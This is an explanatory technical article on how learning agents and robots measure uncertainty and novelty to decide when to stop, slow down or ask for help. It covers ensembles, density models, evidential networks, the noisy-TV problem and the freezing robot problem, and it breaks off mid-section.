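# How learning agents decide when to stop and observe: novelty, caution and what the uncertainty is about

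## What an agent must decide when it meets something new

A learning agent is a computer program or robot that works out how to act from experience instead of following steps written in advance. Its experience is always incomplete, so sooner or later it meets a situation that its training did not cover. It then needs a rule for whether to carry on, slow down, look again, retreat or ask a person. Engineers have built such rules for robot arms, drones and cars, and more recently for language models that operate software. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

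McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) illustrate the difficulty in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* with a ground robot that steers by camera and has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, it might still drive perfectly well, because the colour of a ceiling does not affect what the robot could hit. Yet the images differ from everything in its training, so a detector of unfamiliar images would raise an alarm in every corridor. A traffic cone on the floor would also be new if the robot had never met one. The cone may fill far less of the image than the ceiling does, but unlike the ceiling, it should change the robot's course.

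Novelty is the degree to which an input or situation differs from what the agent has met before. A robot that stops for anything novel will stop for an unfamiliar black ceiling, and since the ceiling stays black, it has no reason to start again. A robot that tracks how sure it is of hitting something can pass under the ceiling and still brake for a cone. The central puzzle in designing a stopping rule is therefore how to use uncertainty about a specific quantity, such as collision, to guide the agent without letting everything unfamiliar halt it.

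### States, actions and value

Reinforcement learning describes the agent's situation at each moment as a state. For the robot, the state includes its position, its speed and the objects around it. An action is what the agent does next, such as turning the wheels by ten degrees. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with distant rewards counting for less, and the value of a state is the average return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, write this as

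$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{l}\, r(s_{t+l}, a_{t+l}) \;\middle|\; s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward and $\pi$ the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward three steps ahead counts for about 73 per cent of an immediate one. Value matters to a stopping rule because an action can earn a good reward now and lead to a crash ten steps later. The immediate reward hides the crash; the value includes it.

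Robots seldom see the whole state. A camera image shows only part of it, so an agent can be unsure where it is as well as what its next action would do.

### Chance and ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty make the return hard to predict. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, so more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but they cannot know the result of the toss until the coin lands.

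Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of an agent's uncertainty may make no difference if the agent must choose immediately. The source starts to matter when the agent can delay, refuse, or act in order to learn, as an agent that is allowed to stop can. Pausing can help it learn what the Swahili word means, but not how the coin will land.

The border between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the agent can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when a learner measures one feature but separate cleanly when it also measures a second. Similarly, a robot may be unable to identify a dark shape from a hundred images taken at the same spot, but identify it easily after moving two metres to the left.

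In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues object that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used to cover too many ideas. They point out that researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty through data density, information and variance, as if these were one quantity. This causes a practical problem in the case of the black ceiling, where a density score can be very high while the variance of a collision prediction is close to zero. A designer who calls both "epistemic uncertainty" has not yet decided whether the robot should stop.

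### Uncertainty about what

Generic uncertainty is a single score for unfamiliarity that leaves open what the agent is unsure about. A common version is high when the input has a low probability under the training data:

$$U_{\text{generic}}(x) = -\log p_{\text{train}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as a camera image. An input drawn from a different distribution than the training data is out-of-distribution. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) lists anomaly, novelty and outlier detection as other names for detecting such inputs.

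Type-specific uncertainty concerns one named quantity $y$, such as the time until a collision:

$$U_{\text{type}}(x, a) = \operatorname{Var}_{w}\left[\hat{y}_{w}(x, a)\right]$$

Each $w$ stands for one model that fits the training data about as well as the others, and $\hat{y}_{w}(x,a)$ is that model's prediction of $y$ if the agent takes action $a$. The score is high when plausible models make different predictions. The models can all predict the same clear corridor under the black ceiling, so the variance stays low there, but their predictions can differ in front of the cone.

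Only the second formula contains the action, so a novelty score is the same whether the proposed action is to accelerate or to stand still, and it cannot help the robot choose between them. Type-specific uncertainty can, provided that disagreement between the models is a reliable sign of uncertainty. McAllister and colleagues warn that neural networks designed to express uncertainty still make overconfident predictions on out-of-distribution inputs, so several models may agree and all be wrong.

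McAllister and colleagues call their approach "task-aware". Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use "task-driven" for much the same idea. They count a new set of environments as out-of-distribution only if the robot's policy has a higher expected cost there than in training. If a drone's policy is insensitive to colour and lighting, the detector should respond to a denser field of obstacles but not to a change of paint. The detector has to observe the cost of actual flights, so it judges the environment after a handful of trials, whereas a variance over predictions is available before the robot moves.

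Value-conditioned uncertainty is narrower still. It is uncertainty about how good or bad an action's outcome would be, and it counts only when the possible outcomes differ in value. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs*, a blog post on agents that cannot see the full state, traces this idea to Ronald Howard, a pioneer of operations research, who observed in 1966 that two equally random processes can have very different economic consequences. He proposed measuring information by what a decision-maker would pay a clairvoyant for it.

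In the post's test case, an agent starts between two possible goals. The right one gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of −10, and the agent can learn which is which only by visiting a square on the far side of the grid. An agent that guesses gets −4.5 on average, and one that never picks gets 0. An agent that first walks away from both goals to check the square, then returns to the right one, gets 1. The information is therefore worth 1, because the best the agent could expect without it is 0. If both goals gave a reward of 1, the agent would be just as uncertain about which was the "right" one, but checking the square would be a waste of time.

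Bickford Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from statistics. For a given decision, they measure uncertainty as the loss an agent should expect from the action that is best given its beliefs. If the loss is squared error, this measure is the variance. Another standard loss gives entropy, information theory's usual measure of randomness. If the loss is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, the uncertainty is 1 in the original maze and 0 in the altered one, the same as Howard's value of information.

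### A bonus or a penalty

Knowing what it is uncertain about does not yet tell an agent whether to approach or keep away. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, cover both responses with one expression:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean value} + \lambda \times \text{uncertainty}$$

Suppose an agent scores each action by adding $\lambda$ times its uncertainty to its estimated value. One action has a value of 5 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has a value of 4 with an uncertainty of 3. If $\lambda$ is 1, the scores are 6 and 7, and the agent tries the less familiar action. If $\lambda$ is −1, the scores are 4 and 1, and it chooses the more familiar one. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly uses a utility function with one parameter, which makes the agent seek risk when it is positive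 and avoid risk when it is negative.

The positive sign, an approach researchers call optimism in the face of uncertainty, suits an agent that rarely receives a reward and can make mistakes without serious harm. Without a reason to explore, such an agent may settle for the first tolerable routine it finds. But even when mistakes are harmless, the approach has a weakness. Ma and Lee note that the bonus is usually added to an estimated reward, which is itself unreliable in unfamiliar places, so small errors spread into the value function. They replace the sum with a weighted average. Where uncertainty is high, the agent mostly ignores the estimated reward and follows the uncertainty; as data accumulates, the weight shifts back to the reward.

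A penalty for uncertainty suits an agent that learns from a fixed set of records, because it can't try an action and find out that its estimate was too high. Safety work also needs the penalty. A robot that has never fallen down a stairwell would learn a lot from falling, so a bonus for uncertainty would draw it over the edge.

A penalty on uncertainty, used alone, can perpetuate itself, because an agent that avoids whatever it is unsure of collects no data there and remains unsure. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the agent may use only policies that are safe under the worst plausible model of the world, the best policy may be excluded at the start. The paper's method uses an ensemble, several models trained separately on the same task, to predict what each action will lead to, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the predictions,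 $\sigma$. When planning, the agent adds a multiple of $\sigma$ to the predicted cost, which makes unfamiliar actions look more dangerous, and another multiple to the reward, which makes them more attractive. A conservative policy takes over when the cost so far plus the pessimistic forecast of further cost reaches a fixed budget, which happens less often as $\sigma$ shrinks. On a remote-controlled race car, the method ended with roughly twice the reward of the conservative policy and kept to the safety constraint throughout. The proof of safety assumes that a safe conservative policy is available at the start and that the models' uncertainty estimates are correct.

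Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. They require every plan to be safe under all plausible models of how, say, a drone responds to its controls, but only one of those models needs to predict that the plan will reach an informative state. If the drone ends up somewhere else, the difference between the prediction and the outcome is also informative.

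Some compromises drop the penalty on danger. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an overcautious agent a separate exploring policy that uses optimistic bounds on both danger and reward. Untested actions look safe until experience shows otherwise. This makes the agent less cautious, but it weakens the protection where the agent has no data.

### The parts of a stopping rule

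A gate is a rule that checks a proposed action and either lets it run or replaces it with a cautious response. Building one requires five choices, and a robot system for tasks such as plugging in a USB connector illustrates all of them. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) pairs the robot's task policy with a safety critic, which learns to estimate the chance that an action will lead to a later safety violation.

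| Choice | What the designer settles | Answer in Shithil and Liu's system |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | How to measure uncertainty | A single network outputs a risk estimate and the strength of the evidence for it |
| Target quantity | What the uncertainty is about | The chance of a future violation, with distant ones counting for less |
| Threshold | How much is too much | One limit for risk and one for uncertainty, both calibrated on held-out data |
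| Response | What replaces a blocked action | A recovery policy learned from human demonstrations |
| Condition for resuming | When normal action returns | The task policy's proposed action meets both limits again |

The gate blocks any action that breaks either limit, so it stops known dangers as well as actions that look safe but have little evidence behind them. Across two simulated tasks and one real one, the system had 13.4 to 57.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than an earlier method that also used a recovery policy. Shithil and Liu do not guarantee that it will prevent every violation.

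The order of the choices matters because a later one cannot repair an earlier one. If the signal is image novelty, a threshold low enough to flag the cone will very likely flag the ceiling too. Response and resumption also have to fit together. The system in the table tests the next proposed action, and its recovery policy moves the robot somewhere else, where the result may differ. If the fallback action, which replaces a blocked one, were to wait, the robot would face the same scene with the same network, and the same proposal would fail the test indefinitely. Other fallbacks include switching to a more conservative policy and asking a mentor (a person or trusted policy) what to do.

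Any gate can go wrong in two ways. A false stop is a stop in a situation where the proposed action would have been safe. A missed hazard is a harmful action that the gate let through. McAllister and colleagues make the trade between them explicit with a rule that calls for human help whenever

$$\mu - \beta\sigma < 2 \text{ seconds}$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted time to collision, $\sigma$ its uncertainty and $\beta$ the designer's degree of caution. Take invented figures: six seconds to collision in both scenes, with an uncertainty of 0.5 under the black ceiling and 3 in front of the cone. At $\beta = 1.5$ the rule gives 5.25 and 1.5, so the robot drives on under the ceiling and stops for the cone. At $\beta = 10$ it stops for both. At $\beta = 1$ it stops for neither, and may hit the cone.

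False stops are harder to count than missed hazards. A missed hazard causes visible damage, but nothing happens after a false stop, so the robot's own record looks the same whether the stop was unnecessary or prevented a crash.

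## Measuring novelty and model uncertainty

McAllister and colleagues' rule subtracts a multiple of $\sigma$ from the predicted time to collision, so it is only as good as the robot's estimate of $\sigma$. An ordinary neural network outputs only a predicted time, say six seconds, and gives no indication of whether thousands of similar training images support it or none do. Some methods of estimating $\sigma$ score the input alone, and others measure how much the prediction would vary if training had gone slightly differently.

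### Scoring the input alone

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. If $E$ is the compressing half and $D$ the rebuilding half, the reconstruction error is

$$U_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

Training lowers this error on the training images. The code is too short to hold every detail, so it keeps the regularities that those images share, and the network distorts an image with different regularities when it rebuilds it. The method needs no labels and takes only one pass through the network. A high error means that the image does not compress in the learned way, which is not quite the same as being new. A blank wall is easy to rebuild, so its error can be low even if the training images contained no blank walls.

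A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training data, which gives the generic score $-\log p_{\text{train}}(x)$ directly. One common kind, the normalizing flow, is a reversible function $T$ that reshapes a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, into the distribution of the data. To score an input $u$, the model runs the function backwards:

$$\log p(u) = \log p_{\text{base}}\left(T^{-1}(u)\right) + \log\left|\det J_{T^{-1}}(u)\right|$$

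The first term is the log-probability of the matching point under the bell curve. The second corrects for how much $T$ stretches or squeezes the space around that point. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, added a flow to an inspection drone's object detector. Each score took one pass and required little memory or time.

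Density models can nevertheless assign a high probability to data unlike their training data. One reason is that the most probable point of a distribution may look nothing like a typical sample. For example, if the values of an image's 1,000 pixels follow independent bell curves centred on mid-grey, the most probable image is plain grey. Its log-probability is about 500 higher than that of a typical sample, yet it would almost never occur. A gate that stops for improbable inputs would let a plain grey image through, even if it came from a covered lens.

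Feng and colleagues describe a second reason. A reversible, smooth function cannot split one bell curve into separate clusters, so the flow leaves thin bridges of probability between them, and an unfamiliar object that falls in one looks familiar. They instead start from a distribution that can learn to have several peaks. They also apply the flow to the detector's class scores rather than to raw pixels, for which earlier work had found counter-intuitive results.

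### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation uses two networks with the same structure. The first, the target, keeps its random initial settings and never learns anything. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, give the novelty score as the average squared error over $K$ outputs:

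$$\epsilon^2(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(u_i(x) - g_i(x)\right)^2$$

where $u$ is the predictor and $g$ the target. The target's outputs have no meaning, and that is deliberate. The predictor can match them only where it has trained on similar inputs, so a large error indicates a lack of training nearby. The cost is one extra network to train and two passes for each input.

### Disagreement between models

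An ensemble takes its uncertainty from the prediction itself. Its members differ because each starts training from different random settings. Suppose five members predict the time to collision, in seconds, for a familiar corridor and for an unfamiliar obstacle:

| Input | Five predictions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 5.8, 6.1, 6.0, 5.9, 6.2 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar obstacle | 2, 10, 9, 3, 6 | 6 | 10 |

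The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the obstacle, this is

$$\frac{(-4)^2 + 4^2 + 3^2 + (-3)^2 + 0^2}{5} = 10$$

The means are identical, but the standard deviations are 0.14 and 3.16 seconds. Under McAllister and colleagues' rule with $\beta = 1.5$, the robot would keep driving in the corridor and call for help at the obstacle.

Members can also predict how noisy the outcome is. The total variance is then the average noise they predict (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their means (the epistemic part). Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, makes a similar split for a controller of an electricity network, using distances between whole distributions of returns. The aleatoric part describes the ordinary risk of running the network. When the epistemic part exceeds a threshold, a slower and more conservative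 optimiser takes over.

If the members predict classes instead of quantities, researchers often measure only the epistemic part of the uncertainty by using mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones. If two members both give a coin even odds, the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one is certain of heads and the other of tails, their average is still even odds, but the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

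A five-member ensemble takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one network. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version continues to do so after training. The agent still has to pass each image through the network many times, with different units off each time, to measure how much the outputs vary.

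Dropout gives less varied predictions than an ensemble of separately trained networks. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, explain that dropout samples all lie around a single trained solution, while separately trained networks can find different ones. They trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. Disagreement, measured by a form of mutual information, was 0.28 in the ensemble and 0.12 between dropout samples. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that researchers in 2019 blamed dropout's poor calibration on this lack of variety and tried to increase the variety by switching off whole blocks, channels or layers.

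Sharing weights between ensemble members can save even more computing resources, but it can also reduce their disagreement even further. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one set of weights, which each member rescales slightly. In Zamyatin and colleagues' test, the members' disagreement on the house numbers was 0.01, and on a simpler task their weights were almost identical. Earlier work had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, so the finding may not hold at every scale.

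### Evidence in a single pass

Evidential networks avoid repeated passes. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes a form in which a network that chooses among $K$ classes outputs the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The parameters act like counts of past cases. If $S$ is their sum, the estimated probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$, and a common measure of uncertainty is $K/S$.

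With two classes, the outputs (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give even odds, but the uncertainty is 0.02 for the first and 1 for the second. The larger counts represent more evidence, like the record of a hundred tosses of a fair coin, while the smaller ones represent a guess made with no evidence. Shithil and Liu's robot system uses an evidential network as its safety critic.

The network learns to output these counts rather than tallying actual cases, so they are not guaranteed to be small for an unfamiliar input. They can be unreliable even in ordinary tests. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports results for intervals that should have contained the true value 90 per cent of the time. On datasets where similar molecules have similar properties, the standard evidential network's intervals did so only 41 to 81 per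 cent of the time. A five-member ensemble came close to the target on only one dataset, where its intervals contained the true value 84 per cent of the time.

### Confident agreement on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier learns boundaries between the classes in its training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs must divide its confidence between those two classes even when the image shows a chair, and if the chair falls far from the boundary, its confidence in one of them can be close to 100 per cent. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues observed in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) that classifiers are often confidently wrong in this way.

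An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose the five members in the earlier example have all learned to ignore small objects on the floor, and the robot is one second away from a cone. They might predict 6.0, 6.1, 5.9, 6.0 and 6.0 seconds. The variance is 0.004, even lower than in the familiar corridor, so the robot drives into the cone.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of agreement in a simple curve-fitting task. An ensemble of ten models, trained on clusters of points, drew similar curves across the gaps between clusters, so the models barely disagreed where they had no data.

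A common remedy is to add a different fixed random function, called a prior function, to each ensemble member. Training makes each member cancel its random function wherever there is data. Elsewhere the cancellation fails, so the members disagree. The choice of function matters, because the usual one, a small random network, was nearly a straight line over the test range and left uncertainty in the gaps between data just as low. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced it with a sum of random waves, uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

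The designer has to choose the length of those waves, which sets how far an input must be from the data to count as unfamiliar. This works when the distance between inputs reflects a real difference in the situation. But a black ceiling is far from a white one when distance is measured in pixels, so a fix for the agent's false confidence in front of the cone could make it treat the ceiling as unfamiliar again.

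### The noisy television

A world model predicts what the agent will observe next. Its prediction error usually falls with experience, and in 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for seeking out places where the error was still high. The idea breaks down when some of what the agent observes is noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the next observation as

$$o' = g(s', a) + \epsilon$$

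where $g$ is the part that follows from the new state $s'$ and the action $a$, and $\epsilon$ is noise with nothing in it to learn. If a television in the room shows static, the model can learn $g$, but its error never falls below the size of the noise. An agent with a bonus for prediction error will therefore stay and watch the screen. A gate that stops the agent whenever the error is high would halt it there for good.

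In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured the effect on a 30 by 30 grid. Each cell in one half has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, the pattern changes at random on each visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so on average the error in a noisy cell cannot fall below $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5^2} \approx 7.07$. After 35,000 steps, they tested what each agent's world model had learned about the predictable half.

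| Signal that guided exploration | Error on the predictable half |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Error against a random network, computed from pixels | 6.84 |
| Error against a random network, computed from position | 2.22 |
| Fall in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise floor | 1.86 |

A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would also score 7.07, so the agent that followed prediction error had learned almost nothing about the learnable half. Random network distillation failed on pixels for a different reason. Its target always gives the same output for the same picture, but every frame of static is one the predictor has never trained on. The problem disappeared when the input was the agent's position, which contains no static.

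Newer methods base the reward on how much of the error the agent can still remove, rather than on the size of the error. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate the error that will remain after learning, and subtract that estimate from the current error. Hou and colleagues compare the current error with a second network's estimate of the previous world model's error. For static, the two are about equal, so the reward vanishes. Ensemble disagreement also fades with enough experience of static, because the members all converge on the same grey average, but this method requires the agent to train several world models.

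Learning progress is less useful as a signal for stopping than for exploring. It is close to zero both for things the agent has mastered and for things it can never predict, so a low value does not show that a busy road is safe to cross. The agent also computes it only after observing the result of an action, which is too late to stop that action.

### How the methods compare

Researchers commonly test calibration and detection separately. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is 90 per cent confident in a group of answers and 70 per cent of them are right, the gap is 0.20. The usual score for detection is AUROC, the probability that a random foreign input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zamyatin and colleagues ran both tests on their networks. They used heavily corrupted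 versions of the familiar photographs for the second column and the house numbers for the last two. The last column gives the false alarms on familiar images when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the foreign ones.

| Method | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, corrupted | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.893 | 32% |
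| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.884 | 32% |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.924 | 20% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.888 | 30% |

The ensemble was best in every column, consistent with the original 2017 work on deep ensembles, but it was still not dependable. Its confidence on corrupted images was off by about 21 percentage points, and in the detection test it raised an alarm on one familiar image in five. At that rate, a robot that checked ten separate familiar images a second would get about two false alarms every second.

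A method can also detect foreign inputs well and still be far too confident about them, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a network is 99.9 per cent confident about every familiar digit and 90 per cent confident about every foreign symbol, its AUROC is a perfect 1. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits. An ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Japanese characters and nearly 1 on characters from other alphabets. Its Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, was 0.01 on digits but 0.61 on the Japanese characters and 0.38 on the other alphabets, a sign of overconfidence. Dropout did about as well at detection and no better on the Brier score. A standard evidential network had a Brier score of 0.19 even on familiar digits, while the paper's own version,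 which uses the density of the training data to set the counts, scored 0.01 on them.

The best method also depends on what the score is for. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, including a set of 10,000 with about fifty labels each. The spread of the labels shows how ambiguous an image is, so it can be used to estimate a network's regret, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. On the set of 10,000, they ranked the methods by how well they identified regret and by how well they detected foreign images. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the foreign images resembled the training set and 0.04 when they did not. Chance does not explain the mismatch, because two runs of the regret test with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.93.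 The rankings agreed more closely when the task was to estimate age from faces, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47.

Paplhám and colleagues trace the mismatch to the detection task itself. The best possible score for it is

$$\frac{p_{\text{foreign}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

which contains neither a prediction nor the cost of getting one wrong. Even a perfect detector of foreign images would therefore treat a harmless change and a dangerous one alike if both were equally unusual.

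Ensemble variance may not fully avoid this problem. It is computed from a particular prediction, but it can depend on what is being predicted less than it appears to. Zanger and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks, the expected error against a random network matches the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. Their formula for the variance contains the training inputs but not the labels. In that limit, two ensembles with the same structure and training images would be equally uncertain about any given image, even if one predicted time to collision and the other predicted the colour of the ceiling. Networks of ordinary size can learn which features their task needs, so a collision predictor might learn to ignore the ceiling. It is not known how this affects the match between the error and the variance, although in a small experiment the gap between them shrank as the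 networks became wider.

Even when the networks in an ensemble have learned the right features, the variance across them measures only how uncertain the prediction is, not whether touching the object would do any harm. If five members disagree about when the robot will touch a strip of hanging ribbon, the variance may be as high as it would be for a cone.

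## How a general novelty alarm can stop an agent from working

If a robot mistakenly stops for a strip of ribbon and drives on two seconds later, it loses two seconds. It loses much more time if another alarm sounds almost as soon as the first clears, or if the first never clears. Both can happen even when each part of the alarm is silent nearly all the time.

### How small alarm rates add up

Suppose a robot monitors 50 features of each scene, such as the colour of the ceiling, the pattern of the carpet and the brightness of the lamps. None of them affects what it could hit. Each is unfamiliar in 1 per cent of scenes, independently of the others, and the robot stops if any of them is. The chance of at least one alarm is

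$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$$

so the robot stops in about 40 per cent of scenes. It gets through ten scenes in a row without stopping less than 1 per cent of the time.

Features of real buildings are seldom independent. The rate would be only 1 per cent if all 50 became unfamiliar together, and 50 per cent if no two ever did. Many features also stay the same from one corridor to the next, so it may be more realistic to apply the calculation to whole buildings. The robot would then work normally in about 60 per cent of buildings and stop in every corridor of the rest.

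The designer could make each alarm less sensitive. To bring the combined rate down to 1 per cent, each feature can raise an alarm in only one scene in 5,000. But if the same limit applies to a feature that matters, such as the shape of objects on the floor, the robot will ignore even a shape that turns up only once in 1,000 scenes.

Merging the features into one novelty score has a similar drawback. If the features are independent, the generic score $-\log p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is the sum of a separate contribution from each. If each feature also follows a bell curve, the 50 irrelevant ones make the score vary between ordinary scenes with a standard deviation of 5, while an object whose shape is three standard deviations from the average raises the score by only about 4. A threshold that flags this object half the time also flags about one in five ordinary scenes.

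### When every action has the same worst case

A cautious agent may rate each action by the worst outcome that it cannot rule out:

$$\text{score}(a) = \min_{w \in W} V_w(a)$$

$W$ is the set of models of the world that the agent treats as possible, and $V_w(a)$ is the value of action $a$ if model $w$ is true. Suppose that driving ahead, turning left and reversing have average values of 8, 5 and 2, and that a serious collision has a value of −100. If $W$ contains every conceivable model, it contains one in which driving ahead ends in a collision, and others in which turning or reversing does. All three actions therefore have a worst-case score of −100. So does standing still, because a shelf could fall on the robot. Since all the actions tie, the robot does whatever its designer chose as the default, which is often to wait. If the designer assumed that waiting is always safe and gave it a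 fixed value of 0, waiting has the highest score and the robot waits.

More experience does not break the tie. A thousand safe trips down a corridor rule out the models in which the corridor is always dangerous, but not the model in which trip 1,001 ends in a crash. The agent needs a reason to exclude that model too. Wendl and colleagues' method, for example, considers only models that are plausible given the data. The worst plausible outcome might then be a scraped wheel on the clear side of the corridor and a collision on the side with the cone, so the agent has a reason to prefer the clear side. A novelty score would leave the two sides tied because it is the same for every action.

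A robot can also get stuck on a choice that involves no serious danger. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) catalogues ways a robot's planning can go wrong, including when two routes score almost equally. If the robot also counts a small penalty for starting to move, then each time it replans, waiting a moment longer scores slightly better than taking either route, so the robot keeps waiting. Howard proposes a penalty for standing still that grows until the robot moves.

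### Exploration paralysis

A gate can also block the experience an agent needs to pass it. If the result of an action varies with a standard deviation of 3, the agent's uncertainty about the average result after $n$ attempts is roughly $3/\sqrt{n}$. A gate that requires this uncertainty to be 1 or less would allow the action after nine attempts, but it blocks the first one, so $n$ stays at zero. The agent can keep observing from where it is, but this may give it no information about the result of the blocked action.

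Howard uses "exploration paralysis" to describe a robot that stays in the area it has mapped even though its goal lies outside. The robot keeps replanning and makes small movements, but never crosses the boundary. He lists possible causes, including a penalty for uncertainty that outweighs the expected benefit of new information, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, and bad memories that the robot associates with anything that looks unfamiliar. He compares robots that learn such habits to insects that have hit a lid so often that they don't try to escape after it is removed.

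His proposed detector looks for three signs over a recent stretch of time:

- The robot almost never enters unmapped space, although its need to do so is rising.
- It replans often and makes little progress.
- It repeatedly prefers to stay because

$$c_{\text{idle}} \leq c_{\text{frontier}} + \lambda$$

where $c_{\text{idle}}$ is the cost of staying, $c_{\text{frontier}}$ the cost of crossing the boundary and $\lambda$ a small margin.

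When the detector fires, the robot adds a bonus for new information. After a set time, it must take the safest available step across the boundary and then several more steps, unless the predicted risk is too high. It also lowers the penalty for uncertainty in places that proved safe, though this can help only after it has visited them. The robot needs to estimate danger separately from novelty, because if it treats all unfamiliar space as risky, the exception for risk will cancel every crossing.

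Howard's account of exploration paralysis, in which a robot gets stuck at a boundary, is plausible, but his paper does not test it. His one experiment puts an agent on a 10-by-10 grid where it can see all the food but does not know which pieces are poisonous. Eating poisonous food leaves a trail of bad memories on the map, which the planner adds to the cost of a route. In one run, the agent took 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away, and bad memories made up 40 per cent of the cost of its chosen route. In another, it went to food five moves away although other food was only four moves away. The agent kept moving and had no unmapped space to avoid, so the experiment shows that bad memories can cause detours.

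### The freezing robot problem

Robots in crowds provide better evidence of paralysis, although their uncertainty is about collisions and has little to do with unfamiliar scenery. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which the robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though there is usually a way through.

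Take invented figures. Three people walk side by side towards a robot in a hall 6 metres wide. Each is half a metre wide, and they are 1, 3 and 5 metres from the left wall. The robot predicts each person's sideways position with a standard deviation that grows by 0.2 metres per second, and its planner keeps two standard deviations clear on both sides. The width that it must avoid for each person after $t$ seconds is therefore

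$$0.5 + 0.8t \text{ metres}$$

After one second, this width is 1.3 metres, which leaves gaps of 0.7 metres between people. The gaps close just before two seconds. If the robot needs three seconds to reach the group, its planner finds no way through, even though the people occupy only 1.5 of the 6 metres.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, call this an "uncertainty explosion". The prediction for each person may be reasonable, but together the predictions block every movement. Engineers first tried to reduce the spread of the predictions. According to Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, some built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others kept the spread fixed at the level of sensor noise, because the robot would soon replan anyway.

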